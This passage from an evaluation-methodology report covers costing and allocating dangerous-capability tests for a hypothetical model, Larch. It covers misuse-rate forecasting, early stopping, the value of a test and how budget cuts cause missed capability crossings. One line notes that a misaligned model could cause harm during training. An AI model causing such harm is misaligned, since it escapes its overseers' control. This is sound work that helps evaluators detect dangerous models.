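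Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to rank highest. They also rely on later prompts resembling the tested ones, whereas real attackers learn from their failures.

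This method would be hard to use on long agent tasks. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. An agent can break into a computer in many ways, so testers would have to estimate each probability by running the task repeatedly, which the method is meant to avoid.

Two other methods make rare answers easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. An answer that this version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which many outside evaluators lack. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000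 and one in a billion, and describes breaking a rare event into stages. If one answer in 100 reaches the first stage, one in 100 of those reaches the second and one in ten of those is harmful, the overall rate is one in 100,000. A tester can still measure each stage with a few thousand samples.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for the worst failures can't replace these estimates. For a determined attacker, though, whether a reliable bypass exists matters more than how often ordinary users would find it by accident.

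### Stopping when the answer is clear

A fixed plan repeats a task that Larch always solves as many times as one where its results vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free program from AISI that determines during a test which runs are still worth paying for.

The evaluator first divides the test into groups (for example, one model on one kind of task), shuffles the tasks and sets a maximum number of runs. As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval for each task and each group, which is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default, if the program's statistical assumptions are right. The group calculation combines the tasks' results and pulls the estimate for any task with few runs towards the group's average.

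The program then applies two stopping rules. The precision rule stops testing when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen, such as 5 percentage points. The stabilisation rule stops testing when further runs barely narrow the interval, which the program checks by fitting a line to the most recent widths and seeing whether its slope is close to zero. Either rule can end the repeats of one task or the testing of a whole group. If neither rule is met, the test runs to its planned end.

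A long series of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, so optstop applies stricter rules to low scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule, so a 5-point target requires an actual width of less than 1 point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten runs of each. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the score at that point with the final score. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed no score by more than 2.2 points. The savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail tasks and 95% for tasks with a continuous score, because a continuous score carries more information than a pass or a fail.

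The benchmarks that Pilditch names are public sets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing tasks, not long dangerous-capability tasks. None of the nine settings triggered the extra caution, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. He checked the extra caution only on artificial data. When the true rate was 0.65%, the program without it stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%, while the program with it continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

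A dangerous-capability test would probably save less, because testers can seldom do ten runs of 200 tasks. With Larch's W of 0.10, narrowing the group's interval to 5 points would take roughly 750 runs, so a plan of 500 runs would end before the precision rule applied. A 10-point target would take only about 190. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller tests save less, but says cutting even a few long runs can save a lot. It suggests trying the program on completed tests before using it to stop a live one.

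For pass-or-fail tasks, optstop's interval describes the average success rate on the tasks in the test, so it mostly leaves out B. If Larch attempted 100 tasks about twice each, optstop might report an interval 10 points wide, but an interval for the average success rate across similar tasks the testers could have chosen would be nearly 20 points wide.

The program can also stop before it has tried all 200 tasks. In the three settings with continuous scores, it would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs. That is enough to estimate an average but not to find out whether Larch can do the task that worries experts most. Testers should require at least one run of every task before any group can stop.

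Testers who want to compare a score with a threshold may not need a narrow interval. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop testing once the estimate is precise enough from rules that stop once there is enough evidence to choose between two hypotheses. If Larch solves 20 of 100 varied tasks and the threshold is 60%, more runs in that configuration are very unlikely to change the decision. If it solves 57, the testers should keep testing, preferably with new tasks.

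### Choosing the most informative tasks

Another way to save runs is to skip tasks whose results the testers can already predict. Methods borrowed from school examinations usually give the probability of success as

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))**

where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The information from one run is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance. If a is 1, a task that Larch has a 50% chance of solving provides about 5.3 times as much information as one it has a 95% or a 5% chance of solving. After each result, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the task that should tell it most.

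Pilditch cites a method of this kind that needed up to 90% fewer tasks. But the program needs values for d and a before it can choose a suitable task for Larch, and evaluators normally estimate these from the results of many earlier models. A new test has no such results. If every earlier model failed a set of hard cyber tasks, their results can't show which of those tasks is hardest, and the time people take to complete a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty for an AI.

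Even good difficulty estimates can mislead, because a new model may be able to do something its predecessors couldn't. The program would rate such a task as nearly impossible for Larch and might never run it. Skipping it matters little when a developer wants a cheap comparison on an established benchmark, but in a dangerous-capability test, the unexpected success may be the most important result. Testers should therefore run every task at least once in these tests and use difficulty estimates only to choose which ones to repeat.

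## How to divide money and time among different tests

If Larch's testers save runs on one test, they can put the money toward another, but they may still run short of people who can build the tests, participants for uplift studies or days with the model before its release.

### Money, people and days

Marking a set of written answers is cheap, but an agent may work on a single task for hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the costs of running agent tests. METR gives the costs of two biology benchmarks and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

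| Test | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | $8 to $2,829 | One agent answering web research questions |
| MLE-bench | About $5,500 | One agent attempting 75 machine-learning competitions |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | One agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks |
| SecureBio's virology test | About $400,000 | Creating the benchmark |
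| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Creating the benchmark |
| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 153 novices over eight weeks |

The agent figures mostly cover a single pass. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can often cut the computing for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences between models. The best published method for agent tests cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

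METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff holds back laboratory trials more than a lack of money does. The trial took four people more than a year, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited novices from among its own employees for a similar study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), but few organisations have both a laboratory and enough staff who have never worked in one. Kapoor and colleagues report that even setting up a benchmark took one person up to a week before they built shared software for it.

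Some cyber tests need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a benchmark of serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Testers can't buy more days before a release. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and Casper note that outside testers had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit.

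Suppose Larch's outside testers want 500 runs of two hours each, and the usage limit allows ten at a time, so the test takes 100 hours. In one week (168 hours), they couldn't repeat the test if they found a fault in the scaffold after the last run, but in four weeks they could run it six times. Charnock and Casper warn that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests, build a scaffold or rerun what failed. But over a longer window, the developer may change the model before releasing it. Testers can save some of their access time by preparing the scaffold on an older model.

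### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose Larch's developer will take no extra precautions unless a test finds that Larch has crossed its biological threshold. The value of the test is then

**V = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × D − C**

where p is the chance that Larch has crossed the threshold, d is the chance that the test detects this, and L is the loss that precautions would avoid, after subtracting what they cost. If Larch hasn't crossed the threshold, f is the chance of a false alarm and D is the cost of the needless delay. C is the cost of the test.

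Suppose p is 2%, d is 80%, L is $500 million, f is 5%, D is $10 million and C is $1 million. These figures are invented. The test avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500, or $8 million. False alarms cost 0.98 × 0.05 × 10, or about $0.5 million, and the test itself costs $1 million, so its net value is about $6.5 million.

If the developer will apply the same safeguards whatever the result, the test can neither avoid a loss nor cause a delay. Only the last term of the formula remains, so the test is worth −$1 million for this decision. It may still be worth running for other purposes. A government could use the result to prepare, and the developer could use it as a baseline for its next model. METR reports that the laboratory trial led several experts to lower their risk estimates and settled a dispute about how much novices can do without AI. Someone other than the developer may therefore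 have good reason to pay for the test.

The formula compares the test with doing nothing, but the developer could also take precautions without testing. The next table gives the expected cost of each policy in millions of dollars for three values of p.

| Policy | p = 0.2% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no precautions | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| No test, precautions anyway | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
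| Test, with precautions only if it detects danger | 1.7 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

With these figures, the test is worth buying for this decision only if p is between about 0.4% and 8%. At 0.2%, the danger is too unlikely to justify a $1 million test. At 10%, the developer should take the precautions without testing first, because a test that misses one dangerous model in five isn't reliable enough to justify skipping them.

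A bigger potential loss can also make the test less useful. If L were $5 billion and p were still 2%, relying on the test would cost about $21.5 million in expectation, mostly from dangerous models it missed, while taking precautions without testing would cost $9.8 million. The formula would still give a value of $78.5 million for the test.

A company that counts only the losses it would bear will buy too few tests. If it would bear a tenth of the $500 million loss, it would value the same test at −$0.7 million and not run it. METR suggests that AI companies pool money for laboratory trials or that government institutes run them. Either would help to reduce the shortfall in testing.

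### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows p or L, so the $6.5 million figure is only as accurate as the guesses behind it. But the developer mainly needs to know which tests to buy, and that choice may stay the same when the guesses change.

Suppose the developer is considering two other tests. A cyber test costs $200,000 and has a 70% chance of detecting the danger, which would avoid a $100 million loss. The chance that Larch has crossed the cyber threshold is 5%. A test of whether Larch could automate AI research costs $500,000 and has a 60% chance of detecting the danger, which would avoid a $150 million loss. The chance that Larch has crossed that threshold is 3%. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a needless delay again costs $10 million. The table shows the value of each test in millions of dollars.

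| Inputs | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All three chances of danger halved | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Cost of delay doubled | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance of biological danger cut to 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Biology test detects only 36% of dangerous models | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The biology test still ranks first if all the chances are halved or the cost of delay doubles. It falls behind the cyber test if the chance of biological danger is below about 1%, so the developer should focus on whether the chance is above or below that level rather than on whether it is 2% or 3%. The last row matters because a study with too few successes, like the laboratory trial, can easily miss a real effect.

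Which tests a developer should buy depends on their cost and its budget, as well as their value. The cyber test returns almost $12 for each dollar spent, and the biology test returns $6.50. A developer with $500,000 should buy the cyber test because it can't afford the biology test, while one with $1.2 million should buy both. When there are only a few tests, a developer can add up the value of each combination it can afford and choose the one with the highest total.

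Forecasters can also improve the guesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of estimates of biological risk narrowed a lot after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. But agreement doesn't make the forecasters right, and according to METR, the trial's result had surprised most of the experts and professional-level forecasters who tried to predict it.

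### Cheap tests before costly ones

Testers can save money by running a cheap screen on every model and a costly study only on models that the screen flags. They can skip the study when a model scores far below the threshold, or so far above it that the developer will strengthen its protections anyway.

Suppose the screen costs $50,000 and wrongly flags 20% of harmless models. The testers run the $1 million biology study only on models that the screen flags, so they find a dangerous model only if both tests detect it. If the screen detects 90% of dangerous models and the study detects 80% of those, the sequence detects 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Even a perfect study would raise this only to 90%, because the testers never run it on the models that the screen missed.

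| Dangerous models the screen detects | Dangerous models the sequence detects | Expected cost of testing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, study every model | 80% | $1 million | $6.5 million |
| 95% | 76% | $0.27 million | $7.2 million |
| 90% | 72% | $0.26 million | $6.8 million |
| 80% | 64% | $0.26 million | $6.0 million |
| 70% | 56% | $0.26 million | $5.2 million |

In this example, the screen is worth using only if it detects at least 86% of dangerous models. Below that, the extra harm from missed models outweighs the savings on studies and false alarms. Testers can make a screen more sensitive by flagging models at a lower score, though they will then have to run more studies. They can also occasionally run the full study on a model that passed the screen, to learn what the screen misses. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has offered to fund research on how well cheap tests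 predict the results of costly ones, because evaluators still know little about this.

Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so a screen that flagged every model that did so would flag nearly all of them and save almost no money or time. Developers also can't run an eight-week trial before each release. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial.

METR would keep running benchmarks on each model and hold a large trial about every six months, covering several models, to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little to the total, though measuring each model's effect separately would take more participants. A dangerous model could be on sale for months before a trial reveals the danger. METR accepts that risk for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later,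 which rules out models with published weights, provided misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The developer also needs to have stronger safeguards ready before the trial ends, because a good classifier can take months to build.

### Overlapping tests and a reserve

A second test is worth only what it adds to the first. Suppose the developer has already run the biology test and could buy another that is just as accurate and also costs $1 million. If the two make mistakes independently, together they detect 96% of dangerous models instead of 80%. The extra 16 percentage points are worth $1.6 million. After subtracting the price of the test and about $0.5 million for extra false alarms, the developer gains about $0.1 million. If the second test detects just one in ten of the dangerous models that the first missed, it adds 2 points, worth $0.2 million, which is less than the test costs.

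Overlap of this kind is probably common. METR observes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across different subjects, and two tests that use the same bad scaffold will miss the same abilities. A developer that has already run one set of biology questions will therefore usually learn more from red-teaming or an uplift study than from more questions. Overlap does less harm when a developer uses a screen to decide which models to study further. If the study would have missed most of the models that the screen missed, the developer loses little by not running it on them.

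Different organisations also pay for the same tests. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group and an auditor each running the same models on the same benchmarks because nobody published results in a form the others could reuse. Some repetition is useful as a check on the developer. But if the developer gives outside testers its full records, they can repeat a sample of its tests and spend the rest of their time on new ones.

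Developers should also keep some money in reserve for surprises such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the AI analysis of the records alone cost about $400,000. Suppose Larch's developer has $1.7 million, exactly enough for the biology, cyber and AI research tests. It could skip the AI research test, which is worth $1.2 million and costs $500,000, and keep the $500,000 in reserve. If there is a 30% chance of a surprise, and spending the reserve on a prompt investigation would avoid $6 million of harm, the reserve is worth 0.3 × ($6 million − $0.5 million), or about $1.7 million. If nothing has happened by a set date, the developer can still run the test.

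A reserve has to include staff and access to the model, since neither is easy to get in an emergency. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could cause harm during training, so the reserve should also be available before the usual round of tests.

### Why cutting the hardest tasks is risky

The hardest tasks are the most likely to reveal a new ability, but they also cost the most, so testers who have to save money may want to drop them. *AutoformBench* (2026) describes running nine models on 341 tasks in advanced mathematics, for $125,606. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved accounted for 52% of that cost.

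Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled the effects of such gaps mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their model places every test on a single scale of danger and assumes that no test reports an ability the AI lacks. The AI's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The tests' sensitivity at level u, written r(u), is the rate at which they detect abilities around that level.

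If the AI's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the testers miss the crossing only if every test between those two levels fails to detect anything. The probability of this is

**P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)**, with the integral running from y* to y.

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the chance that testers still haven't detected the crossing when the AI reaches level 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If they have few tests above level 6 and the sensitivity there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. Better tests at the lower levels help only if the threshold is at one of those levels. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss was above 80% even when the sensitivity at lower levels was four times as high.

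The estimate is also too low on average. With constant sensitivity r, the shortfall settles at about 1/r, or two levels when r is 0.5. Once the AI passes level 6, where there are fewer tests, the shortfall grows because the AI becomes more dangerous while the estimate hardly rises. Officials watching the estimate could conclude that progress had slowed.

Tests also detect the crossing late. If the AI gains one level a year, the average delay is about six months for tests with a sensitivity of 2 throughout and about 18 months for tests with a sensitivity of 0.5.

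If testers spent the whole budget on severe dangers, they would see little sign of danger as the AI approached the threshold, and governments might not prepare in time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between tests of abilities near the AI's present level and tests of more severe ones. They add that an evaluator who starts late has to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

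The figures in the example are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but couldn't work out the sensitivity of either, and they acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests give false alarms, and an AI may be dangerous because of a combination of abilities, which a single scale can't represent. The model is more useful for understanding why gaps are dangerous than for deciding how many dollars to spend on each level.

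*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates cuts to testing budgets. It uses METR's data, in which a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs about twice as much to run. When the simulated testers run short of money, they drop the longest tasks first.

For example, suppose Larch's testers have ten tasks at each of six lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The 32-hour tasks take about half the budget. The testers multiply the success rate at each length by a weight, from 1 for the shortest tasks to 6 for the longest, and add up the results. A total of 14 would cross the threshold. From the shortest tasks to the longest, Larch solves 100%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%, which gives 15.4. Without the 32-hour tasks, the total is 12.4, and Larch appears to be below the threshold although it is just as capable.

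In Bova's simulations, a weighted score of this kind worked well only with a nearly full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late, and often not at all by 2030. METR's time-horizon method worked much better on these smaller budgets. It fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths, so it can use results on shorter tasks to estimate performance on longer ones.

This comparison favours METR's method, because the simulated AIs' success rates followed the same kind of curve that the method fits. Bova also kept the steepness of the curve fixed, although it varied considerably in the real data. An AI that had learned to plan over several days might do much better on long tasks than the curve predicts. Larch's testers could save about half their money by running five tasks at each length instead of ten. The results would be less precise, but they would still include the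 longest tasks.

### Testing what will soon be cheap

Few attackers today could afford to use thousands of dollars of computing on each task, but Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that tests at this price show what many people will soon be able to afford. He found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score, such as GPT-4's on a set of PhD-level science questions, falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. If attacks followed the same trend, one that needs $10,000 of computing today would need between $11 and about $1,100 a year from now.

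Cottier estimates that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting would make the same tests cheaper, but by then attackers could also afford to use the ability being tested, and defenders would have lost the time to prepare. A developer estimating the loss that a test could help avoid should therefore count the people who could afford an attack next year as well as those who can afford one now. This matters most for models with published weights, because the weights will still be available when computing is cheaper.

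Cottier is unsure whether prices will keep falling so fast, and prices for answering science questions may be a poor guide to the cost of a long attack. Spending more on each task also doesn't always reveal more ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the money allowed for each task, but extra money brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work.
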